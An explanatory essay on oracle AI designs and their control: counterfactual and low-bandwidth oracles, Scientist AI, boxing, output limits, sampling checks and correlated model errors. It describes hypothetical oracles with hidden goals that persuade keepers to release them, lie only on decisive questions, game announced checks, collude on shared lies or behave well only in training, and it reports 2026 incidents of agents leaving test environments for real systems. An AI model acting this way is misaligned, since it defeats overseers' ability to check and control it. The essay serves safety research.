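Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies, which would earn between 0 and 25 if nobody read a forecast. The network learned only from erasures, when its forecasts went unread. Its error fell to zero on those forecasts but not on the published ones. Under the toy economy's formula, even a network that forecast the unread cases perfectly would have an average squared error of about 19 on its published forecasts. Anyone who uses a counterfactual oracle has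 to work out separately how much its readers will change the result.

The oracle must also be unable to predict or influence the random device. If it could predict that people would read an answer, every answer it could give would score zero, and it would have no reason to give a good one. If it could influence the device, it would again have a reason to affect something outside its answers. The automatic scoring system needs the same protection.

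Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to another oracle after an erasure, because the original oracle could anticipate this. It would then do best by forecasting a world in which people read the other oracle's answer, so its answer would again depend on the effects of a published forecast. A single oracle can safely answer many questions at once, with its scores added together, because one erasure hides all the answers.

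For safety research, the main limitation is that the oracle's answer has to be scored against the truth without anyone reading it. An oracle can forecast whether a medical treatment will work only if people test the treatment after an erasure. Researchers could similarly ask how often a new model will lie in a test they already plan to run. They could also ask for a proof in a language that a computer can check, since the computer can score the proof without anyone reading it. But to score a forecast about whether a superhuman AI would turn against people, someone would have to build that AI after an erasure and see what it does. A question about the correct theory of friendliness is even harder to score because no event reveals the answer, though people could ask what researchers would eventually publish about it.

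### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but limits what the answers can be. Its users write a list $L$ of allowed answers, leaving out anything that might help the oracle escape. The oracle picks one, people act on it, and the reward depends on what happens next. In the strictest version, the list contains only "yes" and "no". To allow more general answers, the users could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit anything shorter, though that estimate seems hard to make for an AI much more intelligent than they are.

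Suppose the list contains five companies, and the question is which one's shares will do best over the next week. If the oracle's pick comes in at rank $r(o)$, its reward is

$$R(o) = \frac{|L| - r(o)}{|L| - 1}$$

The best company earns the oracle 1, the next best earns it 3/4, and the worst earns it nothing.

Because people read the answer before the outcome is known, the oracle can still make its own answer come true. If investors buy whatever it picks, it can choose almost any company and be right. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer would have been the same if the oracle had said nothing. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely.

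Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggest a way to ask the oracle which of several research projects to fund. People fund the oracle's pick and another project chosen at random, then reward the oracle for how much better its pick does. The second project gives them something to compare the pick with. It also reduces the self-fulfilling effect, since the pick can no longer win just by being the only project with money. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow the comparison to be entirely subjective. But then the oracle earns its reward by impressing the judges, and in safety research a method that looks successful may be more dangerous than one that obviously fails.

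Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs both need each consultation to be a separate episode, so that later events cannot add to the reward. Otherwise, a counterfactual oracle could use a published answer to make its later questions easier, and a low-bandwidth oracle could give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together.

Several low-bandwidth oracles can cause the same problem. Suppose people are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, which allows 32 possible answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. This is safe if they can check the first half and reward the first oracle before they start the second. If they can check only the complete answer, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message, and both would benefit if it led to their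 release.

The need to check each part also prevents people from getting a long text out of a low-bandwidth oracle piece by piece. Five bits can encode any letter of the alphabet, so an oracle could in principle spell out an entire theory of friendliness, but nobody can tell whether a letter on its own is correct.

Here is how the two designs would handle some typical requests from safety researchers:

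| Request | Counterfactual oracle | Low-bandwidth oracle |
|---|---|---|
| How often will this model lie in next month's test? | Works if staff will run the test whatever happens | Works with a list of ranges, unless staff change the model after reading the answer |
| Which of these eight fixes will work best? | Works only if staff try all eight after an erasure | Works if staff also try a randomly chosen fix |
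| Prove that this program never sends out private data. | Works, because a computer can check a proof that nobody has read | Can only pick from proofs that people have already written |
| What would make an AI friendly? | Fails, because no event reveals the answer | Can only pick from theories that people have already written |

An oracle that is indifferent to whether people read its answers has no reason to harm or protect those people. It will give an accurate forecast that starts a panic as readily as one that prevents a disaster. It is also indifferent to who benefits. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker et al., 2026) proves that in almost all two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, public advice that always shows the defender her best strategy also lets an equally capable attacker work out his own.

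### Scientist AI

Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle is an agent that pursues a reward, and they try to make the reward harmless. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues instead proposed Scientist AI, a predictor that would not pursue anything. They divide agency into intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goal-directedness, which means preferring some outcomes to others when all else is equal. A program that learns to sort pictures by fitting the data has no goal in this sense, but it acquires a preference if its designers give one kind of picture double weight. Scientist AI is supposed to be highly intelligent, with very little ability to act and no goals.

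It has two parts, a world model and an inference machine. The world model generates theories of cause and effect that could explain the available data, and gives each theory a probability. Simpler theories start with a higher probability, and a theory's probability rises when it predicts the data well. The inference machine takes a question and a proposed answer and estimates the probability that the answer is true, averaging over the theories.

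For example, researchers might ask whether a certain training method will produce a model that hides its mistakes. Suppose one theory of how models learn has a 70% probability and predicts a 10% chance of this outcome, while a rival theory has a 30% probability and predicts an 80% chance. The answer is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31. The researchers also learn that the theories' predictions differ widely, so trying the method on a small model would help show which theory is right. Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to find informative experiments like this for people to carry out.

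Bengio and colleagues hope their design will eventually help human scientists find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent, and if so how. They would not give this job to an agent they didn't trust, because it could hide a back door in the code. This is a modern version of the oracle route, and they say their design resembles earlier oracle proposals.

The safety of the design depends partly on each question having only one correct probability, given the data and the starting assumptions, so that the predictor has no freedom to choose an answer for its effects. For forecasts that might influence events, users can ask for the probability on the assumption that nobody ever sees the output. This would give them the same kind of answer as a counterfactual oracle without actually erasing any outputs. But if the assumption contradicts something else in the question, the probability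 is undefined and any number would satisfy the training objective. Bengio and colleagues suggest rejecting contradictory questions and having another copy of the AI judge whether an answer would do harm if people saw it.

Human writing also contains many lies and mistakes, so a program that learns to continue human text may repeat them. Scientist AI would treat "somebody wrote X" and "X is true" as separate statements. In an example from the 2026 paper, the training data include the Flat Earth Society's written claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The predictor has to explain why someone would write this, but it can do so while giving the claim almost no chance of being true.

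### What LawZero had built by late 2026

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. Its main publication of 2026, the July paper by Bengio and colleagues, sets out a formal safety argument for the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) summarizes the central rule that training never rewards the predictor for the real-world consequences of its answers. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data. If people later observe what its answers led to, they can include those observations in the data for a new predictor, but only as ordinary facts to explain.

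The 2026 design handles self-fulfilling forecasts differently from a counterfactual oracle. The predictor estimates what would happen if people published each possible forecast, and a separate program looks for a forecast $q$ that would still be correct after publication:

$$q = Q(y \mid x, \text{ people publish } q)$$

Here $Q$ is the predictor's probability that $y$ is true, given the background $x$. For the research program described earlier, both 60% and 1% satisfy this condition. The separate program, rather than the predictor, chooses between them using written rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast that leads to less harm. If no forecast satisfies the condition, as with the warning about the deceptive AI, the separate program can choose the one that comes closest.

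The program can also withhold an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of some specified harm too much. People have to specify the harm, which brings back some of the difficulty of describing human values. The authors admit that a definition of harm that could withstand a powerful optimizer would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They argue that theirs can be imperfect because the predictor is not trying to get around it.

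LawZero was still building Scientist AI in the second half of 2026. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources, which LawZero would use to train and evaluate core components at scale. In September, the Canadian and German governments promised the organization up to 300 million Canadian dollars. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reported that the money would pay for more researchers, computing infrastructure and an office in Berlin. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published on 10 November, described the AI as still under construction.

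Important parts of the design were also unfinished on paper. The safety argument lists requirements for the system that separates facts from claims, but gives no algorithm for it. The authors want to train the predictor from scratch, because a model that has learned to imitate people may have picked up human drives. They argue that this predictor could match the abilities of language models with the same data and computing power, but they had not yet shown this by experiment.

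### How a predictor could still come to act like an agent

The simplest way to turn a predictor into an agent is to query it in a loop and carry out its answers, as in Tallinn's example. Even a single request for a plan carries some risk. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that picking the most likely plans for reaching a goal might resemble maximizing a reward, with the same dangerous side effects. This is a serious limitation on using an oracle to design safe AI, because the design of a new AI is a kind of plan.

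A more fundamental worry, which Yudkowsky raised about oracles in general, is that the predictor could seek information and computing power without anyone asking it to. Bengio and colleagues reply that this would happen only if training favored predictors that had successfully pursued such goals. A predictor that learns from fixed data does not score better by seizing a computer or influencing which data people collect next.

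But an accurate predictor can still steer the world, as an example in the 2026 paper shows. A marker moves one step left or right along a line each turn. If the predictor publishes a probability between 25% and 75% that the next step will be to the right, that becomes the true probability. Suppose the predictor publishes 75% whenever the marker is to the left of position 10, and 25% whenever it is to the right. The marker drifts toward 10 at an average of half a step per turn and then stays nearby. Every forecast is correct, yet the predictor behaves just like an agent with the goal of keeping the marker near 10.

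To exclude this, the paper introduces a condition called consequence invariance. The predictor must treat two possible futures alike if they are mirror images that cannot be told apart using prior knowledge. If it pulls the marker toward 10 from one side, it must pull equally toward −10 from the other, so it cannot drive the marker to 10 from both directions. It could still drive the marker to 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection also depends on how many such symmetries exist and whether people can express them in questions, which the paper leaves for later work. The paper proves that the ideal predictor meets the condition, but a real one will only approximate the ideal.

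The approximation could conceal an inner optimizer, a process inside the network that pursues a goal of its own while making good predictions. The paper's main theorem puts a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

Randomly initialized networks are sorted into groups with similar training error. $R$ is the highest share of dangerous networks in any group, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a million and $C$ were 100, the chance of training producing a dangerous network would be at most one in 10,000.

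The authors expect $R$ to be tiny, because a disaster would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor screens a mental health chatbot's replies and would cause severe harm only if it made 100 wrong safety judgments for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the chance of a predictor making all 10,000 errors would be $10^{-20000}$. They present this calculation as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

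A network with a hidden goal would make all 10,000 errors for the same reason, so the errors would not be independent. The relevant number is then the chance that the network acquires the goal, which could be enormously higher than independence would imply. The theorem follows from its assumptions in a few lines, but nobody can calculate $C$ or $R$ directly. One proposed test is to train many networks and search for dangerous ones with similar training error. Finding many would refute the claim that $R$ is small, but finding none would not prove it.

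Goals could also enter through the theories that the predictor uses to explain its data. Bengio and colleagues considered this in 2025, citing a concern Paul Christiano raised in 2016. They replied that extra instructions make a theory longer, and that 10 additional bits reduce its starting probability by a factor of 1,024. This is a strong argument against theories with an agent added, but a weaker one against a short theory that gives rise to agents by itself, as the laws of physics have given rise to people.

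The 2026 design helps somewhat with hidden reasoning. The predictor can explain its answers in ordinary statements, each with a probability, and training penalizes explanations whose probabilities are inconsistent with each other. But its designers acknowledge that a network might hold beliefs it cannot put into words, which this method would miss.

In an experiment described on LawZero's research page, *Recherche*, researchers disturbed the internal activity of existing language models while the models processed a particular sentence, then asked them which sentence it was. The models identified it easily, often with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances resembled dropout, a common training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. The researchers discuss whether a model could use such signals to recognize that it is in training. If it could, a predictor with a hidden goal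 might answer honestly during training and start to manipulate people afterwards.

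## Confining the oracle and limiting its output

If training can leave an oracle with a hidden goal, its builders need protection that doesn't depend on its motives. Confinement is meant to provide this through physical and informational limits on what the AI can reach, learn and send out. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom classified the methods in their 2012 paper, and Armstrong summarized them in its shorter companion, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*.

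### What each kind of confinement is for

Physical isolation leaves the oracle no way to affect the world except through its answers. Armstrong imagines a cage that blocks radio signals, inside a concrete bunker, with explosives around it that a human guard can set off. He prefers crude barriers to sophisticated ones because a superintelligence might find a weakness in an advanced electronic lock, but without limbs it can't break down a wall. Engineers already understand such barriers well, so he expects little benefit from studying them further.

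The oracle should also have no manipulators, such as robot arms, and little or no control over anything with moving parts. If it controlled a factory, it could build devices that its keepers had never thought of. Armstrong considered removing that possibility a definite achievement.

Resetting the oracle after each answer erases its memory of the conversation. This is meant to prevent plans that take many answers to carry out, such as giving excellent advice for a year to earn trust and then abusing it. But the readers still remember the answers, and if an answer changes their minds, their later questions will reflect that. Resets also slow research, because staff have to explain the whole problem again each time.

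Armstrong thought that limiting the output would be very useful. An oracle that can say only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" needs far longer to persuade people of anything than one that can write essays. He was much less hopeful about limiting the input. A superintelligence can infer a great deal from any question, and people can't calculate how much it reveals, because they would have to draw the same inferences themselves. Some safety work also needs a lot of input, since an oracle can't judge an AI design without seeing it.

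As a further precaution, the staff run the oracle in a simulated environment, on a virtual computer inside another virtual computer, so that an AI that escaped the inner one would still be inside the outer one. Armstrong thought this could help with an oracle that answers highly technical questions, presumably because such questions reveal little about the real world.

Recent incidents suggest that simulated environments can also do harm. In 2026, AI agents left test environments and gained access to other organizations' systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake gave them access, and they took the real systems they found for part of the exercise.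 Of the three models involved, only the newest stopped after working out that its target was real. Suspecting a simulation may lead a hostile AI to behave well in case someone is watching, but it may also make a well-meaning AI less careful because it thinks nobody real can get hurt.

The people confining an AI can also set traps for it. In Karnofsky and Tallinn, Tallinn says he would like to see research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that shut an AI down if its behavior departs from what people expect. Armstrong considered leaving something the AI wants, such as extra computing power, in a place it is forbidden to touch. He thought this would be important during early development but nearly useless against a superintelligence, because such a test is worthwhile only if the AI is not smarter than the people testing it.

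### The answers still reach people

Even a perfect box has to let the answers out, or nobody would have a reason to build the oracle. Armstrong concluded that an oracle in a well-designed box could escape only by getting people to release it. He compares the oracle to a committee of extremely persuasive people who can research every reply thoroughly before giving it. They could promise to end poverty and disease, and could exploit rivalries among the staff.

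Yudkowsky tested a weaker version of this in five role-plays, in which he played a boxed AI and someone else played its keeper. The keeper let him out in three of them. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he wrote that the standard reply to people who want to keep an AI isolated in a computer is that humans "are not secure systems".

We can't infer from five games how often real keepers would give in. Real keepers would have training, colleagues and far more at stake than the $10 Yudkowsky's opponents stood to win, but a real oracle might be far more persuasive than Yudkowsky. The games do show that someone who has decided to say no can still be persuaded to say yes.

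An oracle with a goal of its own might be able to pursue it without leaving the box. Suppose a laboratory asks which of two approaches to AI safety to fund. Both have real merits, but one would lead to more AIs with the oracle's hidden goal. The oracle recommends that approach and gives true reasons, and the laboratory spends ten years on it, even though the box never fails. Armstrong adds that an oracle could become so important to the economy that nobody dares to turn it off.

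He still thought boxing was worthwhile, because imperfect precautions can be combined. A good box leaves people with one channel to worry about instead of many. They can then narrow that channel, and can also reward the oracle in a way that makes manipulation less attractive, as with the low-bandwidth oracle.

### How many bits a useful answer needs

A bit is the amount of information in one answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. Each further bit doubles the number of possibilities that a message can distinguish, so twenty yes/no answers can pick out one of

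$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

possibilities. That is enough to choose one experiment from a list of a million.

The limit has to apply to all the answers together. A probability to three decimal places has about 1,000 possible values, so it carries about 10 bits, as much as ten yes/no answers. Armstrong noted that allowing such probabilities makes each answer riskier but might reduce the number of follow-up questions people need.

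A written theory needs much more. Fifty pages of 2,000 characters each contain 100,000 characters. English is so predictable that each character adds only about one bit of information, so the theory would take roughly 100,000 bits. A neural network with a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) is small by current standards, but it takes up 16 billion bits if each parameter is stored in 16 bits.

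The last column shows how long each answer would take if the oracle sent one bit a minute, day and night.

| Request | Size of the answer | Time at one bit a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether a design is safe | 1 bit | 1 minute |
| Choose one of a million experiments | 20 bits | 20 minutes |
| Write a 50-page theory of safe AI | About 100,000 bits | About 69 days |
| Supply a trained network with a billion parameters | 16 billion bits | About 30,000 years |

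The requests that would do most to replace human research therefore require allowing the oracle the most output. A limit tight enough to make manipulation difficult would also prevent the oracle from providing a theory or a finished design.

A wide channel is risky even if every sentence in the answer is true. The facts partly determine what a theory must contain, but the oracle still chooses the examples, order and emphasis. If it can choose between two equally accurate wordings for each of 1,000 sentences, it has $2^{1000}$ possible versions. It could pick the one with the greatest effect on its readers, and a check for accuracy would pass every version.

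A narrow channel can be dangerous too. If people ask the oracle whether a superhuman AI is safe to release, a false "yes" could cause a catastrophe, even though it is only one bit. Restricting the number of bits limits how elaborate a message can be, but the harm it can do depends on what people do with the answer.

People can sometimes limit the oracle's output by doing more of the work themselves. They could ask for a ten-page training method of about 20,000 bits instead of a finished network, then read it, discuss it and try it on a small network first. The oracle would no longer control each parameter, although its method would still shape what the network learned. For larger designs, people could require a computer-checked proof before releasing them from the box.

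### The loop that turns an oracle into an agent

All these limits on output are less useful if nobody reads the answers. Suppose the health ministry with the malaria problem gets tired of copying its oracle's advice into order forms. It writes a short program that works like this:

1. The program sends the oracle the latest case numbers and asks what the ministry should order to reduce malaria fastest.
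2. It places the order that the oracle recommends.
3. The next day, it adds the results to the data and asks again.

The oracle is still confined, but the program gives it a lasting goal, a record of past events and a way to spend money, so together they are an agent. If the cheapest way to reduce the number of recorded cases is to stop buying malaria tests, the program will stop buying them without any official having read the recommendation.

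In emails of May 2011, Tallinn argued that an oracle that can't predict the effects of changing its own code isn't really more powerful than its creators. If it can predict the effects and makes the changes, it becomes the self-improving AI that people already feared. The oracle that Karnofsky hoped for could improve itself but wouldn't. Tallinn called this situation inherently unstable, because someone could connect the oracle to a "trivial" master program. That program could query the oracle for improvements to the oracle's own code and install them, or it could change the world irreversibly in some other way. A bug or an ambiguous question might be enough to cause a disaster that nobody intended.

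Karnofsky agreed that such an oracle would be enormously dangerous, but he was more worried about its user, because the oracle would help people get whatever they wanted, including control of the world. He compared the loop to connecting a car to Google Maps, which he called "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". He said that a master program that could only send data wouldn't necessarily achieve as much as a well-funded human, but thought the arguments that it would find a way to overpower people were probably correct. In June he added that people don't connect software to something that acts until they are very confident it is safe.

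*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* allows that people might give a tool more freedom over time. They could start by reviewing all its proposals for collecting data, then drop particular checks once experience showed that those parts of the process worked as intended.

After the 2011 emails, Tallinn still gave less than a 10% chance, and probably less than 1%, to a future in which the first general AI was a tool like the one Karnofsky described, had no harmful side effects and was never used to create another kind of AI. Karnofsky replied that this summary captured his main intuitions but wasn't exactly his position. He thought they disagreed more about philosophy and how people would behave than about computers.

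Tallinn has turned out to be closer to the truth about how people behave. Developers now routinely put language models into loops, where a program carries out the model's suggestion, returns the result and prompts the model for the next step. Driverless taxis follow routes planned by software. Karnofsky was right that someone has to decide to make the connection, but he underestimated how tempting that would be when reading every answer is slow and expensive.

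An oracle's owners have to control which people and programs receive its answers, and make sure the people have time to think about them. If an official approves every order the oracle recommends without reading it, the oracle is in effect an agent, just as if a program carried out the orders automatically. The owners don't have to exclude every program. A program that checks a proof and reports whether it is valid doesn't turn the oracle into an agent, because it doesn't carry out the oracle's advice.

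### Answers that are dangerous because they are true

Having careful people read an oracle's output does not prevent harm if those people want to cause it. Suppose an oracle correctly explains when a certain AI model will deceive its operators. The explanation can help the operators repair the model, but it can also help a saboteur bring about the deception.

An oracle might try to avoid this by finding advice that helps only the defender. The theorem by Mattsson and colleagues rules out such advice in almost all games where one side's gain is the other's loss, if the advice is public and always gives the defender the best strategy. The theorem assumes that the attacker can solve every problem the defender can, as well as systems of linear equations.

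A small invented example shows why the advice helps both sides. Each night a guard protects one of two buildings and a thief chooses one to enter. If the thief enters the first building while it is unguarded, the owner loses 3. The loss at the second is 1, and a guarded building loses nothing. If the guard protects the first building with probability $p$, the thief can expect to take $3(1-p)$ there and $p$ at the second. The guard does best by making these equal:

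$$3(1-p) = p, \quad \text{so} \quad p = \tfrac{3}{4}$$

The thief wants the expected loss to be the same whichever building the guard chooses. If he enters the first building with probability $q$, the expected loss is $1-q$ when she guards the first building and $3q$ when she guards the second. Setting these equal gives $q = 1/4$.

Anyone can solve this game without an oracle, but with thousands of buildings, finding the guard's best strategy might be too hard for both the guard and the thief. If an oracle then publishes that strategy, the thief can see which buildings are worth guarding, and therefore which are worth entering. To find his own strategy, he only has to solve a set of linear equations. The theorem matters in practice only if solving such games from scratch is harder than solving linear equations, which computer scientists believe but have not proved.

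Facts can be as hard to share safely as strategies. In another of the paper's games, two players look for a treasure that is in one of two places, and they split it if they search the same place. With no information, each gets half the treasure on average. If only the defender knows where it is, she gets three quarters on average. If the oracle tells everyone, she gets half, so public advice doesn't help her.

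Publishing only some facts can work better. Mattsson and colleagues describe a game with four equally likely situations. In two of them, knowing the situation lets the defender win for certain, and in the other two it lets the attacker win. Publishing everything gives the defender an average score of 0.5, the same as publishing nothing. If the oracle speaks up only in the situations that favor her, she wins those and still scores 0.5 on average in the others:

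$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.5 = 0.75$$

But somebody has to know which facts favor which side, and real questions rarely come with a table of scores.

An oracle can also reveal information by staying silent. In a game where both sides can lose, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker doesn't know which. Without an oracle, the attacker settles for a minor attack, and the defender scores 2. With an oracle acting in the defender's interest that can publish proof that she is strong, the outcome depends on whether it does. If it publishes the proof, the attacker stays away and she scores 3. If it publishes nothing, the attacker concludes that she is weak and launches a major attack, leaving her with −10. Her average score falls to −3.5. An oracle that publicly certified secure AI systems could create the same problem, because attackers would know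 to concentrate on the systems without a certificate.

The defender in this game would be better off if the oracle could commit in advance to saying nothing, but Mattsson and colleagues assume it can't. An oracle's owners can make that commitment for it by not asking the question or by keeping every answer private.

The theorem allows for safer advice if the defender and the attacker don't get the same answer. Developers already restrict some of their most advanced models to approved users at first. Such screening is imperfect, since an attacker may pretend to be a defender if the advice is valuable enough. A defender can also become an attacker herself if the advice lets her sabotage her attacker.

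Another option is to make the advice less exact, so that neither side can work out its best strategy. Mattsson and colleagues expect commercial pressure to work against this, because customers want the most useful answers. A small project that doesn't sell access to its oracle would find it easier to keep its answers inexact. But the more closely the project guards a theory of safe AI, the fewer outsiders can check the theory for mistakes.

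## Choosing questions and checking the answers

Even a well-confined oracle sends its answers to people, who choose what to ask and decide how far to believe the reply. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's 2012 paper includes rules for choosing questions. Each question should be narrow, and people should publish it before asking it. They should also be able to understand the answer, check it, and undo its effects if it turns out to be wrong.

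Publishing questions in advance protects more against misuse by the oracle's owners than against the oracle itself. Outsiders can object if a company plans to ask for a weapon design, and the company can't ask the same question in twenty ways and report only the answer it likes.

Here is how two questions from an imaginary laboratory compare:

| Rule | "Which input makes this monitoring program miss a false report?" | "How should we train our next model to have good values?" |
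|---|---|---|
| Narrow | One program, one input | Most of ethics and most of machine learning |
| Understandable | A few lines of text | May rest on a theory that no reader can follow |
| Checkable | Staff run the program on the input | No test covers every situation the model will meet |
| Reversible | A wrong answer wastes an hour | The model may be in wide use before anyone notices a fault |
| Published beforehand | Harmless once staff have stopped relying on the program | Easy to publish, but outsiders can't tell what a dangerous answer would look like |

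The laboratory can get part of what it wants by asking the oracle a narrower question, such as which of three changes to training will most reduce how often the model hides failed tests. Staff can check the answer by trying all three on a small model and then deleting it. They still have to decide for themselves whether a model that hides fewer failures has better values.

Around the same time, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford group whose researchers wrote the paper, asked LessWrong readers for suggestions. In the resulting thread, *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?*, several readers doubted that any question is safe by itself. One pointed out that the risk also depends on the oracle's design, goal, background knowledge and confinement, and on what people do with the answer. Even "What is 1 + 1?" would be dangerous if the machine responded by using every resource it could reach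 to look for a contradiction in arithmetic.

Another reader wanted to add "using no more than 100 kWh of energy" to every question. The reply was that 100 kWh is enough to create a new entity that does the rest of the work and brings back the answer. Engineers should build limits like this into the machine, where they can enforce them, rather than put them in the question. The 2012 rules are therefore useful only if the oracle's confinement already works.

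### Checking a random sample

An oracle would save people little work if they checked every answer in full. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests instead that people ask only questions they could solve themselves, given enough time, and then thoroughly test about a thousand of the answers, chosen at random.

If a fraction $p$ of all the answers are wrong, the chance that $n$ random checks find no error is

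$$(1-p)^n$$

If an oracle's error rate is 0.3%, the chance that 1,000 checked answers are all correct is $0.997^{1000}$, or about 5%. If all 1,000 pass, people can be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than about 0.3%, in the sense that a higher rate would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. This holds whether the oracle has given ten thousand answers or ten million. But an error rate of 0.3% still allows 300 wrong answers in 100,000. To show with the same confidence that the rate is at most one in a million, people would need to check about three million answers and find no errors.

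The calculation also assumes that checking a wrong answer always reveals the error. If the staff miss half of the wrong answers they check, finding no errors supports only the weaker claim that at most 0.6% of answers are wrong.

The staff have to draw the sample after the oracle has answered. If they announced beforehand that they would test the first 1,000 answers, an oracle could get those right and lie in all the others, and the staff would still calculate a ceiling of 0.3% on its error rate. Armstrong compares drawing the sample afterwards to double blindness in a medical trial, because nobody knows which questions will count when the oracle answers them.

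A reader in the thread proposed a different test, mixing in questions whose answers people already know. Armstrong advises against special test questions because the oracle may recognize them. A problem already solved in textbooks looks different from one that a laboratory urgently needs to solve.

Random checks reveal little about a single decisive answer. Suppose a laboratory asks 99,999 routine questions and one that will determine whether it releases a new AI. An oracle that lies only about the release has an error rate of 0.001%, and a random sample of 1,000 answers has a 1% chance of including the lie. Even if the sample includes it, the staff may not recognize it, because they probably could not have answered the release question themselves.

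The threat of a check is also weaker when more is at stake. Suppose an oracle with a goal of its own gains $G$ from a successful lie and loses $L$ if the staff catch it. If they check a share $c$ of the answers and never miss a lie, lying pays when

$$(1-c)\,G > c\,L$$

If the laboratory checks 1% of answers, the oracle is deterred from lying only if it loses at least 99 times as much from a detected lie as it gains from an undetected one. The loss may be that large for a lie about a minor software fault, but is very unlikely to be for a lie that would get the oracle released. The laboratory should therefore check every decisive answer as thoroughly as it can, or divide the decisive question into steps that look routine and that people can check. Resetting the oracle between steps would make it harder for it to work out what the steps are for.

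### Asking several oracles

Armstrong's other check is to put the same question to several oracles that can't communicate. A lie succeeds only if they all tell the same one. If there are $k$ equally attractive lies and $n$ liars choose among them independently, the chance that they all match is

$$\left(\frac{1}{k}\right)^{n-1}$$

Five liars with 100 lies to choose from would agree once in 100 million attempts.

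The oracles could do better by finding a Schelling point, an answer that each expects the others to give. The economist Thomas Schelling noticed that people who must meet in a city but haven't arranged a place tend to go to a famous landmark. The truth is a Schelling point for oracles because each can work it out alone. If an oracle expects the others to tell the truth, lying will only expose it.

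With a yes/no question, there is only one false answer, so $k = 1$ and any group of liars will agree. The low-bandwidth oracle's short answers make it harder for the oracle to manipulate people, but they also make it harder to catch liars by comparing answers. People can ask for a number, a reason or a counterexample as well, but then they have to let more information out of the box.

If every oracle wants to be released, "this design is safe" could be as obvious an answer for them to converge on as the correct one. Armstrong wanted the oracles to have different motives and not to know each other's, and thought this was one of the few cases in which limiting an oracle's input would help. Copies of one oracle would be useless for the comparison, since each could predict the others' lies by considering what it would say itself.

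### How often language models make the same mistake

Oracles that try to be accurate can also agree on a wrong answer if they learned the same misconception. Researchers have measured how often this happens with language models.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

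Having several models vote on the answer does not solve this problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but it was often outvoted.

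Models also make similar errors when forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to three older models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall exactly together. For human forecasters, it is usually 0.1 to 0.3. All three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes.

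There is a simple way to estimate how much independent evidence a group provides. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied this to language models that had to pick the better of two responses. Ten judges built from small open models had a correlation of 0.21, so they were worth about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their correlation was 0.56, and the three together were worth only 1.4. Adding any number of judges with the same correlation could never bring the total above $1/0.56$, or about 1.8.

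An oracle's users should worry most about the case in which every oracle gives the same wrong answer, because then they have no disagreement to investigate. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, derives a formula for this. Let $M$ models each be right with probability $a$, let $\rho$ be the correlation of their errors, and let $s$ be the chance that a model that is wrong gives the most popular wrong answer. Then

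$$P(\text{all agree on it}) = s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k+j}{k+j}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\rho}-1$$

The product is the chance that all the models are wrong, and $s^M$ is the chance that they are then all wrong in the same way. For three oracles that are each right 90% of the time, the formula gives:

| Error correlation | Chance that a wrong oracle gives the popular wrong answer | All three agree on it |
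|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 in 8,000 |
| 0.5 | 50% | About 1 in 210 |
| 0.5 | 90% | About 1 in 36 |

Liu found that four models from different developers almost never agreed on a wrong answer in competition mathematics. They agreed on a wrong answer for 3% of graduate-level science questions and 14% of the questions in a broad test with up to ten options each. In mathematics, where many different wrong answers are possible, agreement was a very good sign that an answer was correct. On 30 competition problems from 2024, each with 12 candidate solutions, the models' consensus selected a correct solution whenever there was one. This scored 57%, compared with 30% when a model graded its own candidates.

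Comparing oracles should work best for the parts of safety research that resemble mathematics. A question such as "Will this training method make models more honest?" has few possible answers, and oracles trained on the same papers may repeat the field's misconceptions, so they could agree on a wrong answer.

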